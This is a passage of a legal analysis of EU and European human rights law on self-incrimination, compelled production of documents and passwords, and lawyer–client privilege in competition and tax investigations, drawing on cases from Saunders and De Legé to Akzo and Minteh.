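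### An employee whose employer faces the fine

The Commission can fine only the software company, not its engineer, whereas DB risked a personal fine. On the wording of *DB v Consob*, someone who faces no penalty is not "charged" and has no right to silence. If an official asks why the team withdrew the feature, the engineer cannot rely on that judgment merely because the answer would embarrass a manager or cost the employer money.

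The engineer's position changes if the answer could be used in a prosecution under national law. The Court of Justice held that the right to silence may apply even where a regulator's own penalties are not criminal, if national law allows the evidence to be used in a criminal case against the same person. An engineer in a member state that prosecutes individuals for cartels therefore has a good argument for staying silent. Regulation 1/2003 sets conditions on using shared evidence against individuals, which reduce the risk that the answer will be used to prosecute the engineer but do not remove it.

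The engineer cannot use this right to protect the company, because it belongs to the person whose own liability is at stake. The company has its own, narrower right under *Orkem*. An employee who answers for the company can decline a question that would make it admit an infringement, but not a question about who attended a meeting. These two grounds for refusal are easy to confuse during an inspection. An employee who objects because they might be prosecuted themselves may be able to withhold even dates and names, which the company's right does not cover.

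The Court of Justice gave little reason for treating people and companies so differently. It noted that the competition cases involved penalties on undertakings and held that those cases could not apply by analogy to natural persons accused of insider dealing. The European criminal law journal eucrim questioned whether the distinction can be justified and asked whether companies should also have more protection in punitive proceedings.

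The distinction between an individual's broad right to silence and an undertaking's narrow one is easier to defend for a large company than for a firm whose only owner is also its only director. A sole trader is even harder to classify, because EU competition law can treat a natural person who runs a business as an undertaking. *DB v Consob* does not make clear which right such a person has.

### Recording and correcting answers

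An employee's answer during an inspection becomes part of the evidence against the company. Article 4 of Regulation 773/2004, the Commission's detailed rules for competition cases, allows officials to record explanations in any form, from handwritten notes to audio. It also requires them to give the company a copy of any recording after the inspection.

The regulation gives a company a set time to correct, change or add to an employee's answer only if the employee had no authority to speak for it. The Commission can treat an authorised spokesperson's answer as the company's own from the start. A company that names one person to answer questions at the beginning of an inspection therefore gets a better-prepared witness but gives up an automatic chance to correct that person's mistakes.

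The Commission adds the correction to the recorded explanation and keeps the original answer, so anyone reading the file can compare the two. If the engineer said that the team withdrew the feature "to keep the rival out" and the company writes two weeks later that the real reason was a security fault, the Commission will want to know why the engineer did not mention the fault. The company may have a good explanation, since engineers do not always know why managers made a decision, but it will be more convincing if records from the time support it.

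The same regulation has separate rules for voluntary interviews under Article 19. The Commission must tell people at the start why it is interviewing them, that the interview is voluntary, and that it intends to record what they say. It must then give them a copy of the recording to approve, and may set a deadline for corrections. Interviewees correct their own answers, whereas after an inspection the company corrects its employee's answers. The company's interests may differ from the employee's if, for example, it wants to say that the employee acted alone.

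### Laws that compel answers but limit their use

A legislature that wants answers from people with a right to silence can compel them to speak and restrict what happens to their answers afterwards. Martens listed four versions of such a law, from the strictest to the loosest:

- no use of the answers at all in a criminal case against the person who gave them;
- use only in a prosecution for lying under oath;
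- use also when the person gives evidence at trial that conflicts with the answers;
- use in any case, unless the trial judge finds it unfair.

The law in *Saunders* required people to answer company inspectors' questions and allowed prosecutors to use the answers at trial. The European Court of Human Rights found that the trial judge's power to exclude evidence had not protected Saunders. The rules for the Serious Fraud Office limited the use of compelled answers more tightly. After the judgment, Parliament amended the Companies Act and many similar laws through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Prosecutors now generally cannot use answers given to company inspectors unless the accused raises them first, although exceptions remain for offences such as perjury.

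The UK's Competition Act 1998 limits how an individual's compelled answers can be used later. Section 26A lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) require an individual to answer questions, and the CMA can fine someone who refuses without a reasonable excuse. The person answering may also be at risk of prosecution, because the UK prosecutes individuals for cartels, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

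Section 30A therefore restricts the use of the answers. A prosecutor may use them to prove that the person gave the CMA false or misleading information. In a trial for any other offence, including the cartel offence, the prosecutor may use an answer against the person only if the person gives evidence inconsistent with it and the defence has itself brought it up. In a case like that of Saunders, the prosecutors could not have read out the transcripts on their own initiative.

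Section 30A protects the individual much better than the company. It also restricts the use of an employee's answers in a prosecution of the company, but the CMA can fine the company without prosecuting it. The CMA can therefore use the answers, which may be its best evidence, when it fines the company, subject to the company's own protection against forced admissions.

The EU's ECN+ Directive of 2019 sets minimum powers for national competition authorities. Article 9 requires member states to let these authorities summon company representatives and other individuals who may have relevant information. Article 31 allows, but does not require, member states to bar compelled information from being used to punish the person who gave it or that person's close relatives.

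After *DB v Consob*, a member state that imposes criminal-type penalties on individuals for cartels cannot also punish them for refusing to give answers that could establish their liability. It can respect their silence or try to ensure that the answers never establish their liability. Most of the doubt about the second option comes from the bank account example in Martens's dissent. A ban on quoting an answer in court does not by itself stop an investigator from using the answer to find a document and then relying on that document, so the ban may do little for a suspect who has to reveal where the evidence is.

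### Limited compulsion for people in regulated activities

Sometimes the state may compel an answer and use it. In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), speed cameras had photographed two men's cars, and the police wrote to each man, as the registered keeper, to ask who had been driving. Gerard O'Halloran replied that he had, tried unsuccessfully to have the reply excluded from his trial, and was convicted of speeding and fined £100. Idris Francis refused to reply, and a court fined him £750 for refusing.

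Both men relied on *Saunders* and lost by fifteen votes to two. The Strasbourg court considered the nature and degree of the compulsion, the safeguards, and the use of the answer. It reasoned that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain duties that come with a regulated and potentially dangerous activity. The police had asked only who was driving. A keeper committed no offence by failing to name the driver if they did not know who it was and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The prosecution still had to prove the speeding.

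A regulator could argue that people who run banks, chemical plants or large online platforms have also chosen a regulated activity, and that part of the reasoning would carry over fairly easily. But an inspector who asks an engineer to explain why a team made a decision is asking a much broader question than a form that asks for a driver's name. The inspector wants an account of events and motives, which is much closer to the nine interviews in *Saunders*. A rule that makes a company's safety officer state who was on duty when an accident happened would be a better comparison to the driver's form.

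*O'Halloran and Francis* also makes it hard to describe the right as a simple ban on using compelled answers. O'Halloran's reply supplied an element of the offence, and the trial court used it to convict him. The Strasbourg court weighs how much the state demands and what protections apply, although in *Saunders* it refused to let the public interest in prosecuting fraud outweigh the right. Companies and regulators can both find support in that case law, and the outcome in a new industry would be hard to predict.

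### Interviews under the revision of Regulation 1/2003

National competition authorities can now summon people for interviews, but the Commission cannot. Its July 2025 call for evidence on revising Regulation 1/2003 included an option to let the Commission "summon persons and ask them questions" (European Commission, 2025). The consultation closed on 2 October, and the Commission discussed the options with interested parties at a workshop on 15 December (European Commission, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*). The Commission counted more than 80 contributions. The law firm Hogan Lovells described them as split between support for stronger investigative tools, possibly including more structured interviews, and support for tighter limits on how officials use those tools.

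The proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026, and the European Commission's list of planned measures still included it in July. The Commission's work programme lists Article 103 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the legal basis, so the Council adopts the law after consulting the European Parliament. A Commission presentation seen by MLex put that consultation in late 2026 and agreement among the member states in 2027 or later. At the end of 2026, compulsory interviews remain an option for a future law.

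If the EU gives the Commission the power to summon employees for interview, *DB v Consob* will limit that power, since the Charter binds the EU's institutions as well as its member states. The legislators would have to let people at risk of personal penalties stay silent, or limit the use of their answers strictly enough to make silence unnecessary. They would also have to protect the company's right under *Orkem*. The Commission may not make a company state the purpose of its directors' dinners. If it could ask the sales director instead and count her answer as the company's, it would obtain an admission that it could not demand from the company in writing.

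## Incriminating documents that must be handed over

If the sales director can refuse to say what she agreed with her rivals over dinner, officials may ask instead for her notes of the dinner, which could be just as damaging to her. She wrote the notes voluntarily, but an official who threatens her with a penalty is forcing her to hand them over. The Strasbourg court has ruled on such demands since 1993, and its rulings are hard to reconcile.

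### From Funke to Chambaz

In *Funke v France* (1993), customs officers suspected a man of breaking exchange-control rules and used financial penalties to press him for foreign bank statements. They believed the statements must exist but were not certain. According to the European Court of Human Rights' review of its case law in *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), the officers were "unable or unwilling" to get the papers without his help. The court found a breach of Article 6 and held that the special features of customs law could not justify it.

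Three years later, in *Saunders*, the court added an exception. It reasoned that the right mainly protects an accused person's will to remain silent, so it does not cover material that exists independently of that will, even if officials use compulsory powers to get it. The court's examples were documents obtained under a warrant, samples of breath, blood and urine, and tissue for DNA tests.

The court did not abandon *Funke*, even though Funke's bank statements seem to fit the exception, since a bank draws up statements whether or not the customer wants them. In *J.B. v Switzerland* (2001), it took a very similar position. Swiss tax authorities had noticed that a man had made undeclared investments with a certain P. and P.'s companies, and they fined him to make him submit all documents about the companies he had invested in. He could not rule out that the papers would show more untaxed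 income and expose him to a charge of tax evasion. The Swiss government denied that this was a "fishing expedition", but the authorities had been so persistent that the court was not convinced, and it found a violation.

The court did the same in *Chambaz v Switzerland* (2012), where the authorities had fined a taxpayer for withholding all documents about his dealings with a company and its banks. The court cited the passage of *Saunders* that contains the exception but did not mention the exception.

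Most scholars reconciled these cases by looking at how officials obtained the evidence, according to *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (Ligthart, 2022), a commentary on the later judgment. On this reading, a document is independent of the suspect's will only if officials can get it without the suspect's active help. The right against self-incrimination therefore does not apply when police with a warrant take a file themselves, but it does when they fine the owner until he fetches it. The Dutch Supreme Court instead looked only at the material. In its view, the right never covers a bank statement, because the statement exists regardless of who fetches it.

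### De Legé's bank statements

Levinus de Legé, a Dutch pensioner living in Spain, had once held an account at a bank in Luxembourg. Belgian investigators found customer data stolen from the bank, and Belgium passed it to the Dutch tax authorities in 2005. The data identified de Legé as an account holder and gave balances for three dates between 1994 and 1996. Luxembourg's secrecy laws prevented the Dutch authorities from lawfully getting anything more without his cooperation.

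In March 2007 a tax inspector asked de Legé to declare his foreign accounts and send his bank statements for 1995 to 2000. He refused, relying on *Saunders* and *J.B.* The inspector then estimated the unpaid tax and added fines of 100%, including about €875 for 1996. De Legé objected to the fines, and while his objections were pending, the state asked a civil judge to order him to fill in the inspector's forms and hand over the statements. The judge gave the order in November 2008, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. De Legé complied within two weeks.

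De Legé had fought to withhold the statements, but they showed that the inspector's estimates had been too high and so reduced his fines. He still objected to the use of the statements. The advocate general at the Dutch Supreme Court agreed with him, reading *Chambaz* as protecting existing documents too. The Supreme Court disagreed. It pointed out that anyone who hands over a document under compulsion implicitly confirms that it exists. If that were enough to bring the document within the right against self-incrimination, the *Saunders* exception would no longer cover anything.

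De Legé complained to Strasbourg about his fines for both 1995 and 1996, which by then came to about €1,900. The court rejected the complaint about 1995, because the judge's order had covered only accounts held after that year. That left a fine of about €700, and the court examined it to give national courts guidance. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. The authorities must have used some form of compulsion.
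2. The person must face a criminal charge or expect one, or a prosecutor must later use the compelled material in a criminal case.
3. The material must fall within the right. Compelled answers do. In "financial-law matters", documents do not if the authorities can show that they were demanding specific, relevant, pre-existing documents that they knew to exist.
4. If the material falls within the right, the court considers how severe the compulsion was, what safeguards there were and how the authorities used the material. It finds a violation if the compulsion destroyed the "very essence" of the right.

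At the third step, the court distinguished demands for documents that the authorities know exist from fishing expeditions, in which they demand documents that they believe must exist but aren't certain do. It compared responding to a fishing expedition to confessing, because both give the authorities information that they did not know existed. The right against self-incrimination always covers evidence that officials obtain by torture or inhuman treatment, even if they already knew it existed.

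De Legé met the first two conditions because the judge had threatened him with large penalties and he was already contesting a punitive fine. He lost on the third because the authorities knew about the account and the order listed the papers they wanted, whereas the Swiss authorities in *J.B.* and *Chambaz* had demanded "all documents". The seven judges were unanimous, and the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, declined to take the case, according to CDBF's *No compulsion through the request for the production of bank documents*.

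The court required fairly little prior knowledge from the inspector. The stolen data gave three balances, and nothing in the judgment suggests that he had seen a statement, but he knew that there was an account, and banks issue statements for accounts. The forms in which de Legé had declared the account were much closer to compelled answers, but the court did not have to decide about them because the Dutch courts had not used them to set the fines.

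### A named report and "all documents showing wrongdoing"

Suppose a national authority is investigating the sales director personally and could impose a fine large enough to count as a criminal penalty. Officials have found an email in which she told a colleague, "My report on the March dinner is attached," but the attachment is missing. They order her to produce the report and threaten her with a daily fine if she refuses. She wrote it before the investigation, it is relevant, and the officials know it exists and can name it. So she has to hand it over, even if the first page records the prices the directors agreed.

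Now suppose the inspectors order her to produce "all documents showing that you fixed prices", without knowing whether any exist. To comply, she would have to decide which of her papers prove the offence, so handing them over would be a kind of confession. The right against self-incrimination covers this demand. At the fourth step, she would have a strong case if the penalty was heavy and the authority used the documents to fine her.

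A demand for "your notes of the dinner on 4 March" is harder to classify. It identifies the document precisely, but the officials may only be guessing that she took notes. If a colleague has told them that she writes up every business dinner, their guess is about as good as the Dutch inspector's inference that an account had statements. The court has not explained how sure officials must be for a guess to count as knowledge.

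Ligthart doubts the comparison between fishing expeditions and confessions. Interviewers often ask precise questions about things the authorities already know, and the right still covers every answer. If prior knowledge doesn't matter for answers, it is not obvious why it should matter for documents. Ligthart also points out that the court has never explained why the right excludes independent material. The exception would be justified if the right only guarded against unreliable evidence, since pressure can produce a false confession but not a false blood sample. But it is difficult to defend if the right also protects a suspect's freedom not to help the prosecution, as many writers assume.

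Another problem with the first explanation is that bank statements are just as reliable when officials are only guessing that they exist. *Funke* and *J.B.* make more sense if the court was worried that people who hand papers over reveal that the papers exist and that they have them. The US Supreme Court has reasoned in a similar way. On that view, handing over de Legé's bank statements revealed little about their existence or his possession of them that the inspector did not already know, and the test in *De Legé* is better than the explanation the court gave for it.

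### What companies must produce under EU competition law

The Commission can order a company to produce a document without knowing that it exists. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's demand for minutes of cartel meetings, although the Commission plainly did not know which minutes the company had kept. The same demand made to an individual suspect would have looked a lot like a fishing expedition.

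Later judgments followed this approach. In *Amann & Söhne* (2010), the General Court held that requiring a company to produce existing documents cannot by itself breach its rights of defence. In *Qualcomm* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a company cannot refuse to produce a document merely because it does not exist yet, and that the *Orkem* test applies to such documents too.

The EU courts do not see this as a conflict with Strasbourg. In the PVC cartel case of 2002, the Court of Justice considered *Funke*, *Saunders* and *J.B.* and found that both lines of case law require compulsion and an actual interference with the right. Both do, but they differ on what counts as an interference. The Court of Justice requires a forced admission, whereas in Strasbourg's case law forcing someone to find papers that officials only suspect exist can also count.

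### Keyword requests and Vivendi

The Commission now often demands documents by search term. It names some employees, a period and a list of words, and the company must produce every document that matches. Vivendi and Lagardère, two French media groups, challenged such requests. The Commission had approved Vivendi's takeover of Lagardère in June 2023, subject to conditions, but suspected that Vivendi had begun running Lagardère before it had permission. In September 2023 it ordered both companies to produce documents under the EU Merger Regulation, which gives it much the same power to demand information as Regulation 1/2003.

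The European Commission wanted all documents sent or received by named people between January 2020 and September 2023 that concerned certain topics or contained certain search terms. According to Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's sweeping demand for messages*, the requests covered executives, employees and journalists, and included WhatsApp, SMS, Telegram and Signal messages. They extended to any personal device used at least once for work. If a keyword appeared anywhere in a conversation, the company had to produce the whole conversation for the period.

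The General Court dismissed both challenges on 3 June 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Competition* (2026), the judges accepted that the requests could seriously interfere with private life. They considered this justified because the requests were limited to certain people, dates and search terms, had safeguards for sensitive data, and picked up private information only incidentally. The judges also thought that companies could frustrate investigations if they could withhold anything stored on a personal device. Lagardère argued that searching employees' phones would break French criminal law. According to Slaughter and May's *General Court rules on European Commission's document gathering powers in merger investigations* (2026), the judges replied that EU law takes precedence and that the French law in any case did not punish people complying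 with such a request.

Neither company seems to have relied on the right against self-incrimination. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) lists the main issues in both cases, including privacy, journalists' sources, proportionality and misuse of powers, but not self-incrimination. The companies did call the requests "exploratory" when arguing that the Commission had misused its powers. The rulings are therefore weak authority on self-incrimination, though strong on privacy. Vivendi has announced that it will appeal.

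Meta complained more directly that the European Commission was on a fishing expedition. In 2020 the Commission ordered it to produce every document handled by three managers that contained certain phrases, and threatened a fine of €8 million a day. The phrases included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over* (2023). The General Court upheld the request in May 2023, holding that the Commission may demand information if it can "reasonably suppose" that the information will help to show whether there was an infringement. In February 2026 Advocate General Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss Meta's appeals. Rantos said that a large volume of documents does not by itself make a request unlawful, Courthouse News reported.

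"Fishing expedition" means different things in the two courts. In Luxembourg, companies use it to complain that a request is too broad or based on too little suspicion. In Strasbourg, it describes a demand for documents that the authorities do not know exist. The Commission knew that Vivendi's executives had phones and mailboxes, but presumably not which messages contained its search terms. If the whole mailbox counts as the document, the request resembles the one in *De Legé*, where it was enough that the authorities knew about the account. If each message counts as a document, it resembles the one in *J.B.*, where the authorities wanted everything about certain companies. *J.B.* is the closer comparison, because a keyword search is meant to find out which documents exist.

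Keyword searches help the Commission's case because software picks out the messages. Nobody at the company has to judge which ones are incriminating, so the company admits very little by producing them. That argument fails for the part of the Vivendi request that asked for all documents on certain topics, because somebody has to decide what each message is about. An individual suspect who received such a request would have a reasonable argument against it under *De Legé*, but under current EU law a company does not.

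### Documents that officials find for themselves

If officials search an office and find the sales director's report in a drawer, the right against self-incrimination hardly applies, because she has not had to fetch the report, confirm that it exists or identify it as relevant. The *Saunders* exception expressly includes documents that officials acquire under a warrant, and even scholars who look at how officials obtained the evidence accept that example.

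Officials must still respect privacy and the rules on inspections when they search. Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid* reports that in July 2025 the General Court partly annulled a Commission decision to inspect the tyre maker Michelin. The court stressed that the Commission must give sufficient reasons before it searches a company's premises. Such an objection concerns the grounds for the search and does not depend on whether the documents incriminate anyone.

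A written demand is usually less intrusive than a dawn raid, but an individual has a stronger self-incrimination argument against the demand. An authority that isn't sure whether a document exists may therefore be better off searching for it.

### Passwords

A locked phone combines the two situations, because officials have found the device but need its owner's help to read it. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this in *Minteh v. France* (2026). In November 2017, French police stopped Lamin Minteh for driving without a seatbelt. They found a block of cannabis resin, €6,680 in cash with traces of drugs on the notes, and a phone, as well as three more phones at his home. In custody, he refused to give the passcodes, although an officer warned him that refusing was a separate offence. French law punishes refusal with up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000.

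The police gave up trying to unlock the phones and relied on their other evidence. The courts convicted Minteh of drug offences and of refusing to disclose the codes, and an appeal court sentenced him to four years in prison for all the offences. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the conviction for refusing.

On 19 May 2026 the court unanimously declared his complaint inadmissible as "manifestly ill-founded". It agreed that the police had used compulsion and that Minteh faced a criminal charge. But it held that the police wanted the codes only to reach the data on the phones. The data existed independently of his will, the police already had the phones, and forensic tools could have given them access without his help. The court rejected his separate privacy complaint because he had not properly raised it in the French courts.

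The decision is hard to reconcile with *De Legé*. The police did not know which messages were on the phones, so under the *De Legé* test for documents they were arguably fishing for evidence. The court restated the other steps of *De Legé* but omitted that test, relying instead on the fact that the police already had the devices. It also cited *De Legé* among the cases in which it had found a violation, although it had found none in that case. One way to reconcile the two decisions is to apply the stricter test only to papers that the suspect still holds.

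In Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026), the legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas argues that the court looked at the wrong piece of information. The code existed only in Minteh's head, and his knowledge of it would help show that he controlled the phone. Escobar Veas sees no real difference between making suspects reveal a password to incriminating messages and making them say where they hid a murder weapon. He also objects that nobody proved the police could have opened these particular phones, and that under the court's reasoning the right against self-incrimination shrinks as forensic tools improve.

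The second objection seems stronger. After *Minteh*, a suspect whose phone no laboratory can open might still have a claim, which would give the most protection to people with the best encryption. The first objection is a good reason to stop prosecutors from using a suspect's knowledge of the code as evidence, but it does not show that the messages themselves should be protected.

National laws already differed. Fair Trials, a campaign group that intervened in the case, told the court that suspects in Belgium and in England and Wales can go to prison for withholding a code. Dutch law did not oblige suspects to give one, but the Dutch Supreme Court had allowed police to press a handcuffed man's thumb onto his phone. It reasoned that he only had to tolerate this, whereas giving a code would have required him to make a statement.

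In a company inspection, an administrator can usually unlock the company's own systems, so personal codes matter mainly for phones that employees also use for work. If officials already hold the phone, an employee who faces prosecution will find it hard to withhold the code by invoking the right against self-incrimination. But the court in *Minteh* also relied on safeguards in French law, including a judicial authority's involvement and proof that the owner had used the device in the offence. Officials who demand a code without comparable safeguards can rely less on the judgment.

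### What Strasbourg has not decided about companies

The Strasbourg court does not appear to have ruled on whether a company can refuse to produce incriminating documents. Funke, Saunders, J.B., Chambaz, de Legé and Minteh were all individuals, although the court has applied the criminal side of Article 6 to companies in *Menarini* and in tax cases. In *De Legé* it described the EU case law from *Orkem* to *Qualcomm* as part of the legal background, without approving or criticising it.

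A company could argue that the Charter must protect it at least as well as the Convention does, so the Commission may not use penalties to make it search for documents whose existence is uncertain. The test in *De Legé* has no express exception for companies. The Commission could reply that the court based the right on an accused person's will to remain silent, which means little for a company, and that *DB v Consob* keeps separate rules for people and companies. It could add that the guarantees of Article 6 need not apply with full force to competition fines.

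The Commission's position looks stronger, mainly because business regulation depends heavily on companies producing their records. If the Strasbourg court decides the point, the case will probably arise from a national authority's demand for documents, because a company cannot bring a complaint against the Commission there.

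## Which letters and emails with lawyers are protected, and how a claim is checked on site

A company that has to hand over its own incriminating records can still withhold its correspondence with outside lawyers. The Commission may not read a law firm's messages in a manager's mailbox, even though they might be the most useful evidence there. In 1982, the Court of Justice derived this protection from the laws of the member states.

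### The two conditions in AM&S

In the Court of Justice's *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982), a British-based company had withheld papers from the Commission's inspectors, claiming they were legally privileged. In July 1979 the Commission ordered it to let the inspectors read all of them in full. The company accepted that the Commission could decide which papers were protected, but wanted it to decide from a description, which an independent third party would check if the officials doubted it. The Commission objected that its inspectors could never be sure what the papers were, and that arbitration might delay an investigation until it was useless. The French government, which supported the Commission, argued that EU law contained no rule protecting lawyers' correspondence, so the Commission could read it.

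The Court agreed that letters to and from lawyers can be business records, which Regulation 17 allowed the Commission to demand. But it held that EU law must take account of principles that the member states' laws have in common. All of them protected correspondence with lawyers to some extent. Some did so mainly because of the legal profession's part in upholding the rule of law, and others because people need confidential advice to defend themselves. The Court found that the national laws agreed on protecting written communications that met two conditions:

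- the client and lawyer communicated for the purposes of the client's rights of defence;
- the lawyer was independent, meaning not employed by the client.

The Court read both conditions into the regulation and limited the protection to communications with lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. Because it adopted only what the national laws shared, companies from countries with generous rules got less protection against the Commission than they had at home.

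The Court applied the first condition generously and did not require that someone had already accused the company of something. The condition covers everything that client and lawyer write to each other after the Commission opens its procedure, and earlier communications related to the same subject. Almost all the disputed papers concerned legal opinions from late 1972 and the first half of 1973, around the time the United Kingdom joined the Community. The company had wanted to know how to avoid conflict with the Community authorities, particularly over competition law. The Court held that this purpose met the condition, although the Commission did not issue its order until six years later. The Court annulled the order for those papers and left it in force for others on the company's list.

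A company that asks an outside lawyer whether a plan complies with competition law can keep the answer confidential, even if nobody suspects it of anything yet. The software company's dozen messages would be protected. The company may choose to show them to the Commission, for example to prove that it acted in good faith.

### Internal notes and papers written for a lawyer

Lawyers' advice is of little use to a company if only the person who received it can safely write about it, so in *Hilti v Commission* (1990) the Court of First Instance extended legal privilege to internal notes that only report the text or content of an outside lawyer's advice. The law firm A&O Shearman warns people writing such notes to be careful about adding their own opinions or commercial judgement. The manager's note to the board is protected if it only reports that the law firm thinks withdrawing the feature is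 risky, but the company will struggle to protect any sentence adding that the extra sales would be worth the risk.

In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd and Akcros Chemicals Ltd v. Commission* (2007), the Court of First Instance considered whether papers that a client writes before speaking to a lawyer are protected. In February 2003, Commission and British officials inspected the two companies' premises in Eccles, near Manchester. They found a two-page memo from February 2000 in which the general manager of Akcros described practices that might break competition law. Somebody had noted on one copy that the manager discussed it with an outside lawyer by telephone six days after writing it. The companies said that the manager had gathered the information to get that lawyer's advice.

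The Court accepted that clients sometimes have to prepare summaries or working papers so that a lawyer can understand the facts. Such papers can be privileged even if the client never sends them to the lawyer. But the client must have written them exclusively to seek legal advice in exercise of the rights of defence, and the company must prove that this was their purpose. That purpose must be clear from the papers themselves or from the circumstances in which the client wrote them and the officials found them.

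The memo failed this test. The general manager had written it at a superior's request, and it asked the superior to agree to two recommendations. It did not mention legal advice. The note of the telephone call and the lawyer's time sheet proved only that the manager and the lawyer had discussed the memo afterwards. The companies also pointed to their competition compliance programme, which outside lawyers had helped to run. The Court replied that such programmes serve many purposes besides legal defence. In any case, Akzo's programme told staff to put questions of this kind to the outside lawyers directly and orally, which the manager had not done.

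The Council of the Bars and Law Societies of the European Union, which intervened in the case, wanted the Court to look at a document's dominant purpose. That test would suit the way companies work, since an employee who discovers a possible infringement will usually tell a superior as well as a lawyer. The Court chose the stricter test because companies often hide competition infringements carefully, and it did not want to weaken the Commission's powers more than necessary. An honest internal warning can therefore become evidence for the Commission if its author first sends it to someone other than a lawyer.

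### Legal privilege under the Charter

In 1982 the Court of Justice had no binding Charter to rely on, but it has since found a second basis for legal privilege in Article 7 of the Charter.

In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies v Vlaamse Regering* (2022), the Court of Justice considered an EU directive that required advisers to report potentially aggressive cross-border tax arrangements. Member states could exempt lawyers bound by professional secrecy, but an exempt lawyer still had to remind the other advisers of their own duty to report. The Flemish bar association and others objected that these reminders would reveal who had consulted a lawyer.

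The Court agreed and held that Article 7 protects legal advice as well as legal defence, and covers the existence of the advice as well as its content. The right can be limited if the law provides for the limit, the essence of the right stays intact, and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Preventing tax avoidance was such an aim, but notifying other advisers was not strictly necessary because they already had a duty to report. The Court declared the requirement invalid insofar as it made lawyers notify advisers who were not their clients.

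The bar association had also relied unsuccessfully on the right to a fair trial in Article 47. JD Supra's *Your secret is safe with me* explains that the Court saw no link between the advice and any court proceedings, and that a possible future dispute over the tax arrangement did not make the advice defence work. Article 7 protected the advice even though it was unrelated to the client's defence.

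Two years later, the Court of Justice ruled on a Luxembourg law firm's refusal to obey a tax authority. The authority had ordered the firm to hand over everything about its dealings with a client on company law, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-432/23 / Judgment* (2024), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency. Luxembourg law did not specially protect tax advice unless the client risked prosecution. The Court held that Article 7 protects a lawyer's advice "whatever the area of law to which it relates". It found Luxembourg's exception for tax advice so broad that it infringed the essence of the right, an infringement that no public interest can justify.

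### Advice unconnected with any investigation

Officials in the Commission's competition department hold to the older, narrower rule in a policy brief, *Legal professional privilege in competition law investigations* (Kadar, Abbott and colleagues, 2025). On their reading, privilege covers correspondence with an independent EU-qualified lawyer for the purposes of the rights of defence, internal reports of that correspondence, and papers created exclusively to seek such a lawyer's advice. In a footnote, they set *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* aside as a case about cooperation between tax authorities. HSF Kramer's *No change for in-house lawyers' EU legal privilege status* (2025) points out that the brief does not necessarily give the Commission's official position.

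Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Dashes Hope for Expanded Role for In-house Counsel* (2025) criticises the officials for not explaining how their rule fits with a judgment that expressly covers legal advice. Other law firms treat the question as settled. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Legal Professional Privilege and In-house Lawyers* tells clients that communications with outside lawyers no longer need any connection with the rights of defence to be protected. Dionnet, Bonine and Fernandez De La Puebla conclude in *Legal professional privilege in EU competition law* that all advice from outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area is now protected.

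The General Court does not seem to think so. In August 2026 it refused to suspend the Commission's request for documents from Broadcom, an American technology company. The court restated both conditions from *AM&S*, including the connection with the rights of defence, according to Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware*. But the disputed documents came from in-house lawyers, who fail the other condition, so the link to the defence did not affect the outcome. The ruling was also only interim. Broadcom's main case is pending, and the company has appealed against the order, as Blake Morgan's *The importance of obtaining legal advice from external counsel* reports.

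The critics have the better argument on the substance. The Charter binds the Commission in competition cases as much as in tax cases, and in 2022 the Court of Justice cited *AM&S* to explain why clients must be able to consult a lawyer freely. A client's expectation of confidentiality doesn't depend on which department later wants to read the advice. The Commission could reply that Article 7 allows limits, that legislation may express them in open terms, and that the courts have made this limit precise since 1982. The Luxembourg case weakens that reply, because a rule that leaves advice unprotected unless it relates to the client's defence looks a lot like one that leaves tax advice unprotected unless the client risks prosecution.

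The disagreement mainly affects advice on other areas of law that happens to be relevant to the suspected infringement. Even on the officials' reading, *AM&S* protects most advice about competition law, and inspectors may not take papers unrelated to the subject of the inspection. Suppose that before withdrawing the feature, the software company asked a law firm whether data protection rules required this. The firm's answer could show whether the company had an innocent motive, but the company did not ask for it with a competition case in mind. Article 7 should protect it, but the Commission may well dispute that, and the company would then have to use the procedure for contested documents.

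### A disputed document, step by step

The company first claims legal privilege over the particular document. It must give reasons for the claim but does not have to reveal the contents. In *Akzo* the Court of First Instance said a company can support its claim by explaining who wrote the document and for whom, what their jobs were, why the author wrote it, where the officials found it, and how the company had filed it.

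The officials often ask for a cursory look, which means glancing at the layout, heading or title without reading the text. This resolves many claims, since a law firm's letterhead is easy to recognise. The company may refuse if even a glance would reveal what the document says, but it must explain why. A typical example is a handwritten page with no lawyer's name on it.

At Eccles, the companies' representatives refused for that reason. They gave way after the officials warned them that refusing would obstruct the investigation and could bring administrative and criminal penalties. The leader of the inspection team then went through the papers with a representative beside her. The Court held that the Commission had broken the rules by forcing the companies to let her look at the memo and some handwritten notes. It did not object to her looking at two emails exchanged with an in-house lawyer.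 The headers of those emails would have shown the sender and recipient.

If the officials are still not convinced, or the company won't let them look, they can put a copy in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels. Sealing it assures the company that nobody will read it in the meantime, and the Commission that nobody can alter or destroy it. The team leader did this with both copies of the memo, but she put the notes and emails straight into the case file because she was sure they were not privileged. The Court held that putting them in the file was a second breach, because the companies had given reasons and the Commission had not yet formally rejected them.

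The Commission must then make the first decision on the claim, even though it is also the investigator, because in *AM&S* the Court of Justice refused to leave that decision to an arbitrator or a national authority. In *Akzo* the companies wrote to the Commission within a week to defend their claim. The Commission gave a provisional view on 1 April, invited comments and formally rejected the claim on 8 May, while the envelope was still sealed.

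Even then, the officials may not open the envelope until the company's deadline for going to court has passed. The deadline is two months, according to WilmerHale's *EU Court Clarifies Limits on Legal Privilege in European Commission Investigations*. An action for annulment does not by itself stop the Commission from reading the document, so the company must also ask for interim relief before the deadline.

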